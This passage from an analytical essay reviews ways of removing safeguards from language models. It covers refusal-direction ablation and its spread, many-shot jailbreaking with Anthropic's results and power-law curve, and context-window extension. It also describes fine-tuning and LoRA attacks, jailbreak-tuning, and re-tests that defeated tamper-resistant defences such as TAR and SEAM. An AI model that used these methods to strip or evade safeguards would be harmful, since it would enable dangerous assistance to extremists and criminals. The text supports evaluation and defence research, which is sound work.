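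In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues improved on this in three ways. First, they used ablation, which removes however much of the refusal direction each activation contains. Subtracting a fixed vector takes the same amount away from every activation, so somebody has to choose the amount, and a poor choice leaves some refusal behind or garbles the output. Second, they showed how to write the edit into the weights. Third, they tested it on enough models to make a coincidence unlikely.

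A tester at Meta could therefore have tried a crude version of this technique in July 2023. Meta had the weights and a large collection of harmful prompts from its red teamers. Steering was public, although the refusal experiment was not. The tester could not have known that one direction would be enough in models of every size up to 72 billion parameters, or that the edit would barely change test scores. A crude test would also have been of little use in deciding whether to release Llama 2, because fine-tuning was the more obvious threat and would remove refusals more thoroughly.

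### Does cheaper removal add risk?

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that ablation makes it slightly easier to jailbreak an open-weight model, but argued that it does not substantially alter the risk of releasing one, because fine-tuning was already well known to strip refusals. The argument is strong for attackers with some money and skill, because ablation saves them little. One capable person can also upload a stripped model, made by either method, for thousands of others to download.

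Uptake suggests that ease mattered more than this allows. In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 ablated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News ran the story as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). They outnumbered models whose safeguards had been removed in other ways, a comparison NPR took from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. Ablation overtook fine-tuning even though fine-tuning had a head start of at least eight months.

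The tenfold rise is good evidence that making a stripped model has become routine, but it doesn't measure how many people use these models or what for. The method was published in 2024, so the earlier figure comes from its first year, when any count would have been low. Both figures count uploads, and one original model can account for many of them, in different sizes and compressed formats.

Automated tools probably account for much of that. The user of one such tool gives it two lines of instructions, and the process can finish in a few minutes, according to the NPR story on WXXI News. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that senior staff at a leading laboratory once did this job and that a $400 laptop is now enough. Alice sells safety testing, and his laptop claim can only be true of fairly small models, because the largest open-weight ones do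 not fit on such a machine. Even so, the tools let people use the method without understanding it, and for most people the need to understand it was a larger obstacle than $5 of computing.

Some companies now host stripped models, so customers don't need a suitable computer either. SC Media summarised a TechCrunch report on one company that offers modified open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3, through a web browser or programming interface. The company says it wants to help defenders move quickly by letting them reproduce what attackers would do. Customers can add their own filters, and the company says it is working on preventing violence, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Some security firms told TechCrunch that such models were useful for advanced red teaming, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models themselves. Unlike a downloaded model, a hosted one has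 an operator who can see requests and close accounts.

#### Evidence of actual harm

In April 2026, NCITE demonstrated stripped models to members of Congress in a closed-door event that *Politico* reported on. According to the committee's notice, *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), NCITE's latest findings show extremists turning increasingly to models without safeguards. NCITE (2026) also mentions its recent brief on uncensored and ablated models, and in September NCITE (2026) announced another demonstration on Capitol Hill ahead of the anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. A live demonstration can show that a stripped model will answer a dangerous question, but not how often people ask such questions or whether the answers would help them.

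The evidence from individual cases is weak. NPR describes accounts on X that claimed to have used ablated models to make pornography. It also cites a report by the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. That account does not establish that the model was ablated, that its answer was accurate, or that the person did anything further.

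Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, worries more about the encouragement ablated models give than the information they provide. He told NPR that some respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which could draw an isolated person further in. This seems plausible, and tests that score the accuracy of harmful answers would not measure it. Hosted chatbots also pose this risk to some degree, since some parents have accused them of encouraging children to harm themselves.

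Evidence from crime is somewhat better, though it isn't specific to ablation. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a systematic study of uncensored models, cites earlier research that cybercriminals increasingly use them to power malicious services. These include models made by fine-tuning, merging several models, or other alterations, and some of those methods are older than ablation. The study therefore supports the view that models stripped of their refusals do harm, but it is weaker evidence on whether a cheaper way of stripping them adds to that harm.

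In one of NPR's examples, drawn from Alice's research, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended an automated ablation tool. The person asking evidently did not know how to remove the safeguards and probably would not have set up a training run. A ready-made uncensored model might have worked just as well, though, and there is no indication of whether the calls took place.

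The two sides are partly arguing about different people. Arditi and colleagues were very probably right about well-resourced attackers, and two years of use have produced no evidence against their view. Cheap removal has plausibly widened access for people with little skill and little commitment, but nobody has measured by how much. Measuring this would require knowing what these people would have done without ablation, and they run the models on private computers that neither developers nor researchers can observe.

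Stripped models also have legitimate uses. Hunter suggested that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that AI models, much like search engines, are tools for processing and retrieving information, and that a handful of companies should not decide what is acceptable. He thinks reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

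He is also preparing in case sites such as Hugging Face take ablated models down. According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report* notes that hosting sites can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. That description doesn't fit an ablated model well, because nobody trained it for anything new and it still does everything the original did. Removing ablated models would inconvenience people who rely on ready-made files, but anyone with the original weights could make another in a few minutes.

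## How did many-shot prompting work on models released before it?

Unlike refusal-direction ablation, many-shot prompting does not change a model's weights. The attacker puts the real question at the end of a long fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. Anthropic published the technique on 2 April 2024, after briefing other AI developers. Its researchers had tested it on five models already in use: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two open-weight models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

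### An ordinary ability at a larger scale

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends on an English word, the model will usually translate it without being told to and without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and have known about it since GPT-3 in 2020. More examples usually help. Google DeepMind's *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), which came out two weeks after Anthropic's post, reported significant gains on a wide range of ordinary tasks when prompts held hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a few.

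A long run of compliant answers works in the same way, except that the task is to answer harmful questions. Refusal training counteracts this, so the model nearly always refuses after a handful of examples, but it often complies after a few hundred.

Versions of the attack with only a few examples are older. Rao and colleagues proposed one in May 2023, two months before Meta released Llama 2, and Wei, Wang and Wang (not the Wei who pruned Llama 2's weights) studied another that October. Also in 2023, Wolf and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that if a model uses its prompt to infer what sort of text it is continuing, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. Anthropic judged that ordinary safety training was enough to stop the short versions.

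At the start of 2023, most models' context windows were too small for the long version of the attack. A typical one held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted a million. Anthropic said it published the attack partly because it was so simple that others would probably find it soon. A tester in mid-2023 could have made the same guess from the known short attack and the growth in context windows.

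### What happened as the examples piled up

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer to four kinds of request as the researchers added examples to the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
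| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Anthropic summarised the results as no effect at 5 examples and consistent success at 256. "Consistent" fits some tests better than others. At 205 examples, the model still declined most violent or hateful requests. In a separate test that tried to make it insult people who had asked harmless questions, it did so more than 90% of the time at 256 examples. The rates in the table were still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

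The scoring seems more trustworthy than in many jailbreak studies. Claude 2.0 itself was the judge, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test answers. Another part of the team then repeated the attack on HarmBench with its own code. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best of the other attacks that HarmBench had recorded against Claude 2.0.

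The examples didn't have to be on the same topic as the final question. Deceptive requests still succeeded when the examples covered every harmful category except deception, but failed when all the examples came from discrimination. An attacker who lacks the dangerous knowledge they want can't write examples that contain it, but it appears that they can use varied harmful answers on other topics instead. Anthropic generated its examples with an internal model that hadn't been trained to avoid harm, and noted that a public model without safeguards could also generate them.

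### The power law

The researchers also measured something finer than success rates: the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer, which they could track even when it was too small for the answer ever to appear in a sample. On average it followed a simple curve:

−mean log P(harmful answer | *n* examples) = C × *n*^(−α) + K

The left-hand side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. On the right, *n* is the number of examples, C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly adding examples makes it more likely, and K is a floor that remains however long the prompt gets.

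If we use natural logarithms and the invented values C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one example gives 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Sixteen examples give 4 ÷ √16 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%.

Suppose the developer hardens the model and doubles C to 8. The attacker then needs 64 examples to get back to 1, since 8 ÷ √64 = 1. With a single example, the harmful answer's probability drops from about 2% to 0.03%. A tester who used only short prompts would record a safeguard more than 50 times stronger, while the attacker would need a prompt only four times as long. If hardening had instead halved α and left C at 4, the attacker would have needed 256 examples. If it had reduced α to zero, extra examples would not have helped. Raising K to 2 would also work, because the probability could then never exceed about 14%.

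These invented values suit a one-word answer such as "yes". For a full paragraph, the formula describes the probability of one exact piece of text, which is always tiny, so the measured values are in the hundreds. Developers can still use the shape of the curve to forecast what longer prompts will do.

The same kind of curve appeared on six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is some evidence that the attack relies on general in-context learning. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without damaging that useful skill. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples, and a developer can't assume that a bigger model will resist the attack better.

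Anthropic's researchers offered a simplified explanation of the curve, in which one component of the model averages all the examples and the rest of the model answers from that average. As the number of examples, *n*, grows, their individual quirks cancel out, and the remaining effect on the expected success rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers left it to others to test whether real models work this way.

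In a later paper, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that reading *n* harmful examples shifts a model's activations in roughly the direction that fine-tuning on those examples would. They recorded how two small open-weight models represented the same harmful request as the number of examples before it increased. With one example, the activations lay among those of other harmful requests. They moved steadily towards the activations of harmless requests, and by 16 examples they were on the harmless side. The derivation is an approximation that assumes small steps, and a two-dimensional picture of two models is weak evidence that the two processes are equivalent. If the account is broadly right, though, many-shot prompting gives an attacker without the weights a temporary form of the fine-tuning attack.

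### Training the weakness away

Anthropic measured the curve at several points during its usual training, which combines supervised learning from example answers with reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for good answers. Both raised C and left α about the same. Anthropic then trained a model on many-shot attacks paired with harmless answers, but its post said this fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak". The model also became less likely to answer a harmful question asked on its own, but adding examples still raised the probability at the same rate as before.

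Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result with Llama 3.1 8B. (Panickssery also ran the early refusal-steering experiment and co-wrote Anthropic's paper.) They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal. On one set of harmful questions with 48 examples in the prompt, the original model answered appropriately about 55% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 98% of the time. The curve also flattened, and on some test sets the slope vanished. The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless puzzle from examples, and it refused fewer innocent requests than the original.

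Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from Anthropic's because they included attacks that disguise the markers for user and assistant. Prompt length may also explain the difference. Anthropic trained on prompts of up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so it was testing whether the protection would extend to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested on up to 48, which was within the range covered in training.

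They estimated that on one set of questions the hardened model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They took this to be four times the model's context window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens, but *ChatQA 2* (2024) puts the window of the Llama 3.1 models at 128,000. If the projection is correct, the attack would start working again well within the length that Meta supports.

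*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which appeared three months after Anthropic's post, reported that Meta's mitigation effectively neutralised longer attacks, even with 256 examples. Meta was testing its own defence, and at only one length. A less optimistic study of several model architectures, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks* (2025), attributed the weakness to basic limits in how these models process long contexts.

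Any such training came too late for Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which were already out when Anthropic published the attack. Even in later models, it helps mainly against attackers who can send text but can't change the weights. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that anyone who has the weights can undo the training.

### Defences that stay with the provider

The most effective defense in Anthropic's tests put a warning before the user's text, telling the model that the question might be a trick, and a short reminder after it. In one test with 205 examples, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt instead cut it only to 54%. The researchers didn't measure how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use.

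A provider can add such a warning to a hosted model soon after a new attack appears, but anyone running a downloaded copy can leave it out, just as they can delete Llama 2's default system prompt. The same is true of the defence that Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose, which adds one fixed example of a refusal to the end of each prompt, and of removing the markers that make fake turns look real. An organisation that builds a service on an open-weight model could use any of these defences against attacks by its customers, but it would have to know about them and install them itself.

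### Lengthening a released model's context

Llama 2, as Meta released it, accepts at most 4,096 tokens. Because of this limit, Anthropic's researchers attacked the 70B model only with yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy, which are short enough for many to fit in one prompt. About 128 examples were enough to make it give the malign answer, as they were for the other four models.

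That doesn't show that the released Llama 2 would explain how to commit a crime. In the Claude 2.0 experiments, a harmful question and its full answer took up roughly 300 tokens (70,000 tokens spread over 200 to 250 examples), so about 13 would fit in Llama 2's context window. With 16 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at most 6% of the time. Llama 2 might behave differently, but its short window probably protected it from the more serious form of the attack.

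However, people can lengthen the window after release. A model needs some signal of where each token stands in the text, and the Llama models supply it by rotating parts of the activations through an angle that grows with the token's position. Beyond the trained length the model meets angles it has never seen, and its output can fall apart. In June 2023, a month before Llama 2's release, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, described a way round this. They squeezed the positions of a long text into the range that the model already knew:

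position used = actual position × (trained length ÷ new length)

The method stretches a window from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 by dividing every position by eight, so the 24,000th token gets position 3,000. With at most 1,000 steps of further training, it extended the windows of first-generation LLaMA models to up to 32,768 tokens. The researchers worked at Meta, so the company had good reason to expect that others would lengthen Llama 2's window.

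Others have lengthened the context windows of open-weight models after release. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) describes doing this to the Llama 2 models with YaRN, a September 2023 refinement of the method. *YaRN* (2023) reports that the original experiments needed a few billion tokens of additional training, several orders of magnitude less than the main training run. Some versions need no additional training, according to *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025), because the software can rescale the positions while the model runs. *ChatQA 2* describes Gradient AI lengthening the context window of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, a chat model that already had refusal training.

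At 300 tokens per example, a Llama 2 with a 32,768-token window could fit more than 100 harmful answers in its prompt instead of 13. This would probably weaken its refusals, but that is an inference, because Chen, Wong and colleagues tested their extended models on finding a hidden password, predicting text and summarising long documents, not on harmful requests. A model with an extended window may also learn less from distant examples than one trained on long texts from the start, which would make the attack less effective. But additional training can itself weaken refusals, even when the data are harmless, as Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2.

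Many-shot prompting matters little to an attacker who holds the weights, because ablation is quicker and works without a long prompt. The risk is greater when one person runs the model and another attacks it. For example, a business might extend a chat model's context window so that it can read contracts, then put the model on a public website. Its customers can't access the weights, but they can send longer prompts than the original developer could have tested on the released version. Anthropic warned companies that a seemingly harmless update, such as a longer context window, could allow attacks that nobody had looked for before deployment. The people who make such an update to an open-weight model may have no safety testers.

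## Do safeguards built to survive tampering hold against attacks their authors did not test?

Adding a warning to the prompt protects a model only where someone installs that warning, so a developer who publishes weights needs a safeguard that is built into the weights and still works after people edit them. The ability to survive such edits is called tamper resistance. Researchers have proposed dozens of these safeguards in the past few years, mostly to withstand fine-tuning, and have often reported strong results. Most of these safeguards failed when other researchers attacked them with different settings, longer training, or a method that requires no training.

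### How fine-tuning attacks developed

Fine-tuning repeats one small step many times:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient gives, for each weight, how quickly the model's error on the training examples (its loss) would grow if that weight increased. Subtracting the gradient from the weights therefore reduces the loss. If the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, each subtraction makes the model more likely to comply with such requests.

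Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in October 2023 that ten such examples badly weakened the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 7B. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) reports that the same researchers also used ten examples to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20.

Lermen and colleagues brought the cost down for large models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a table of weights *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone, trains two thin tables, and adds their product:

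W′ = W + BA

A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 10 columns, and A has 10 rows and 1,000 columns, the attacker trains 20,000 numbers, or 2% as many. This saves most of the memory that training needs, which is how someone with $200 could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that training on harmless data also weakens refusal. Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They computed gradients for Llama 2 7B on 100 batches of harmful examples and 100 batches of harmless ones, then plotted them in two dimensions. The two sets overlapped, so a training step that fits harmless data may also make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. This evidence is only suggestive, because the plot leaves out the dimension in which the two sets differed most.

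Researchers at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI later combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks in a method called jailbreak-tuning. The harmful examples in the training data include a jailbreak, such as a trigger phrase or an instruction that makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse. The model learns to obey the jailbreak, and the attacker then uses the same one in prompts. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note that the original work was designed for a covert setting, where an attacker has to get harmful data past a hosted service's checks. Someone with the weights faces no checks and can train on harmful data alone.

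### Safeguards that prepare for fine-tuning

The best-known defence rehearses the attack while the developer still has the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call it TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this means pushing the activations that the model computes on dangerous text towards random values. Training then repeats a cycle of four steps. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how much harmful ability has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next rehearsed attack does worse. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

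a × average of T(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a rehearsed attack, T is large when the attack has worked, R is large when the model has lost ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance between T and R. An exact calculation would have to trace how every original weight affects the outcome through all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate this by working out which changes would improve the attacked copy and applying them to the original.

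The choice of T mattered a great deal. Training the model to maximise the attacker's loss made that loss very high for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text worked better, holding the attacker back throughout the whole simulated attack.

The TAR paper's abstract claims that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The main results cover up to 26 attacks, which by default ran for 500 steps. An undefended Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and 35.2% on average after one. RMU, an earlier method of erasing knowledge, lowered the score to 31.2%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 64.9%. TAR also lowered accuracy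 on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

TAR did much less for refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training. (The paper's text gives TAR's figure as 61.7%.)

SEAM, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in May 2025, lets the attacker train but makes the training ruin the model. It adjusts the weights until the gradient on harmful examples points the opposite way from the gradient on harmless ones. The quantity it minimises is

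cosine similarity (harmful gradient, harmless gradient)

which is −1 when the two are exactly opposed. Take a model with two weights, a harmful gradient of (2, 0) and a harmless gradient of (−1, 0). An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 subtracts (0.2, 0) from the weights. The loss on harmful examples falls by about 0.4, as the attacker wants, but the loss on harmless examples rises by about 0.2. SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers in advance, so that the attacker has further to go and does more damage on the way.

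In the main tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM-protected Llama 2 7B on 1,000 harmful examples at several strengths. Weak attacks left the model harmless. Strong ones cut its average score on four general tests from about 51% to under 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them. Wang and colleagues describe this as a no-win situation for the attacker. They count an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness score ends above 10% and its general score stays above 30%, and no attack in the main comparison met both conditions.

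Another result from Wang and colleagues does meet that definition. They built SEAM with half of the harm categories in their data and attacked it with the rest. The weakest attack left the model with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. An undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 27.1% under the same attack, so SEAM helped but did not stop the attack. They also said that future work should examine attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities while training it on a specific harmful task.

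### Changing small details of the attack

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes the activations for harmful questions towards random noise. They chose these two because both papers stated their threat models clearly, and they kept their attacks within those threat models. They tested the models that the original researchers had released, and switched to a newer version of the TAR model at its researchers' request.

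RepNoise's creators reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 of them. Their code fed in the training examples in a fixed order and always took the most likely next word, so the attack came out the same way every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran the attack five times with different random seeds. They found that trying different seeds could be enough to make either RepNoise or TAR fail.

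An attacker keeps only the best run, so getting past a defence that stops four runs in five takes about five runs. In a test of only one run, that defence will usually appear to work.

Qi and colleagues made other, equally ordinary changes. They used a different implementation of the same training procedure and changed the format of the prompts in the final test. For TAR, they also changed how the step size varied during training and tried training on harmless biology text, which TAR was designed to let the model keep learning from. Results varied drastically with details like these, and some contradicted the original claims.

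They also found that some methods said to erase knowledge had left it easy to recover. Accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test used for TAR's results on dangerous knowledge, was sometimes unrelated to whether the model had lost the knowledge. A score near 25%, the level expected from guessing, is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than it appears.

TAR's designers tested it against far more attacks than most papers in the field do, and they reported that its robustness varied against LoRA-style attacks and some unfamiliar step sizes. They also explained that they had included some of the attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. That is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it meant they had, in effect, tuned the method on part of the test, so the final score is a poor estimate of resistance to attacks they did not test.

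Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims about safeguards, modeled on burglary ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and nobody takes it as a guarantee that the safe can't be opened. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may still make tampering harder for some attackers.

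### Searching for the attacker's best settings

An attacker who fails with one set of training options will try another, so a fair test has to do the same. TamperBench, a toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, automates this search. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and an optimiser tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with Souly and colleagues' method, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test.

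That limit on lost ability changes the results because, without it, the search can pick a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. Under unrestricted fine-tuning, one Qwen model's general-knowledge accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, the worst-case harmfulness of all 21 models exceeded 0.74. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had defended and released. The TAR version did best, with worst-case harmfulness 0.12 below the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that gap came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent protection may therefore come from making the model less capable.

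Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences with the default settings from each original paper and applied each one to three undefended models. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut Llama's general-knowledge accuracy from around 40% to under 10%, but average harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70.

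The defences did better against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and tuned a defence called Booster to resist it, harmfulness on one model after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that hosts a fine-tuning service can set such limits, and several of these defences were designed for that setting, but someone who has downloaded the weights chooses the number of steps and the data.

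TamperBench tends to overstate attacks somewhat because it takes the best of 40 noisy results, and the models it tests are small. But in preliminary runs on two larger models, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples took Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and Qwen3 32B to 0.86, slightly higher than their 8-billion-parameter versions.

### Training for longer

An even simpler change is to train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and argues that each protects the model only against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. The developer has to choose those limits before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train.

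They tested six of the fifteen defences on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (TAR and SEAM were not among the six). They first tuned most of the defences to work well. Then they fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three step sizes, measuring harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way.

In all 72 runs the defended model ended more harmful than it began, by an average of 0.372 on the same scale of 0 to 1, though the smallest increase was a negligible 0.022. The evidence is stronger for Llama 3.1 8B, where at the largest step size the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so the defences did not delay the attack by much either.

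One combination held, with the VAA defence keeping the Zephyr model's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. However, VAA also reduced the model's starting general score from 0.664 to 0.425. In some other runs, the attacked model became more compliant but less capable. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked a Qwen model defended with VAA, its harmfulness ended at 0.241 while its general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is roughly what a self-destructive defence aims for.

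Each run used one random seed and one dataset. Stopping at 3,375 steps is also arbitrary by the researchers' own argument, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not have lasted beyond that point.

A review of the field by Casper and colleagues found a similar gap, according to Hossain and colleagues. Papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences lasted several hundred steps when people other than their designers tested them.

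A difference of that size is small in terms of money. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material, cost about $200. That is two cents a step, so several hundred steps would cost less than $20. Resistance to 10,000 steps would deter some casual users, but not anyone with a modest budget. According to the post, these were small models, each step costs more on a large one, and nobody had rigorously studied whether the number of steps needed also grows with size.

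The number of training steps is also a poor measure of an attack's effort. Steps differ in how far they move the weights, and a step can use 4 examples or 64, so two papers that both report "1,000 steps" may describe very different attacks.

### Removing refusal without any training

TAR and SEAM are designed to resist attackers who train the model, and SEAM's defense works only against those who follow the harmful gradient. Refusal-direction ablation edits the weights without training, so the attacker never follows a gradient.

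Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried ablation on both defences and also tried prefilling the start of the answer. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them on several sets of harmful questions, including BeaverTails, with a language model judging the answers. For each question they tried ablation at every layer and at three strengths, 96 versions in all, and counted the attack as successful if any version got a harmful answer.

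| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | General knowledge, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 68.0%, 67.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 63.0%, 61.5% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 47.4%, 48.4% |

The first three columns of percentages are attack success rates on BeaverTails. The last uses a single version of the ablation attack, chosen in advance.

Ablation removed most of SEAM's protection, and the attacked model kept nearly all of its general knowledge. The attack did not trigger the damage that was supposed to deter attackers. On the other two sets of questions, ablation succeeded 93% and 96% of the time.

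Allowing 96 attempts per question inflates the attack's success rate, and Kuo and colleagues tested by how much. When they used separate questions to choose one version of the ablation in advance, it still succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM on BeaverTails. Ten versions chosen this way reached 70%. A single version chosen at random reached only 4%, so the attacker needs to do a little preliminary work.

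The results for TAR are harder to interpret because the paper's figures disagree. Two sets of results for the same attack both give 26% on BeaverTails, but on HarmBench one gives 33% and the other 77%. A third experiment, also on BeaverTails with Llama 3.1 8B, measured ablation's success rate at 83% against TAR, 98% against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Differences in set-up may explain some of this. TAR seems to have resisted ablation better than SEAM did, but it is unclear by how much.

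TAR may have done better because it made the model less capable overall. The protected model answered only 47.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the undefended one, so it may also answer harmful questions poorly. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar loss in the version of TAR that its designers released, so the retraining by Kuo and colleagues probably didn't cause it.

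The retraining also weakens the comparison in other ways. To limit wrongful refusals, Kuo and colleagues trained TAR against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues had used 64. They also trained SEAM on different data than its designers used. Neither change is likely to explain SEAM's failure, because opposing the two gradients leaves the model's knowledge in place and does not hide the refusal direction. Kuo and colleagues conclude that any safeguard that suppresses harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge will remain open to simple attacks.

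*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tamper resistance should cover more than resistance to harmful fine-tuning. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes, and may never need to change the weights.

### Untested attacks and uninvented ones

None of these attacks required a new discovery. Arditi and colleagues published ablation in June 2024, two months before TAR appeared, and the SEAM paper of May 2025 cites their work. The idea of prefilling was older still. The random seeds, step-size schedules and extra training in the other re-tests were choices that any user of standard training software makes.

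The claims made for TAR and SEAM differed in scope, though. Tamirisa and colleagues defined tampering as any attack that directly modifies the weights. Ablation fits that definition, but they trained and tested TAR only against fine-tuning, so their evidence was narrower than their threat model. Wang and colleagues limited SEAM's threat model to harmful fine-tuning. Ablation falls outside it, but the ablation result does contradict their broader hope that the method gives a model "intrinsic resilience against malicious manipulation attempts". A developer who read only the abstract could easily have mistaken the narrow claim for the broad one.

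The re-tests therefore show that researchers often failed to try existing attacks, and they provide much less evidence about attacks that nobody had invented yet. The closest to a newer technique is jailbreak-tuning in TamperBench. One form of it was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with a mean harmfulness of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning with well-tuned settings reached 0.82, and LoRA reached 0.81. A tester who searched hard using only the 2023 methods would have reached nearly the same conclusion about these models.

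These failures are partly encouraging for developers, because an independent team using public methods could have found most of them before release. OpenAI did some of this testing itself when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. But no safeguard on record has withstood every known attack, kept the model useful, and then faced a new attack, so nobody can estimate from the record how long such a safeguard would last.

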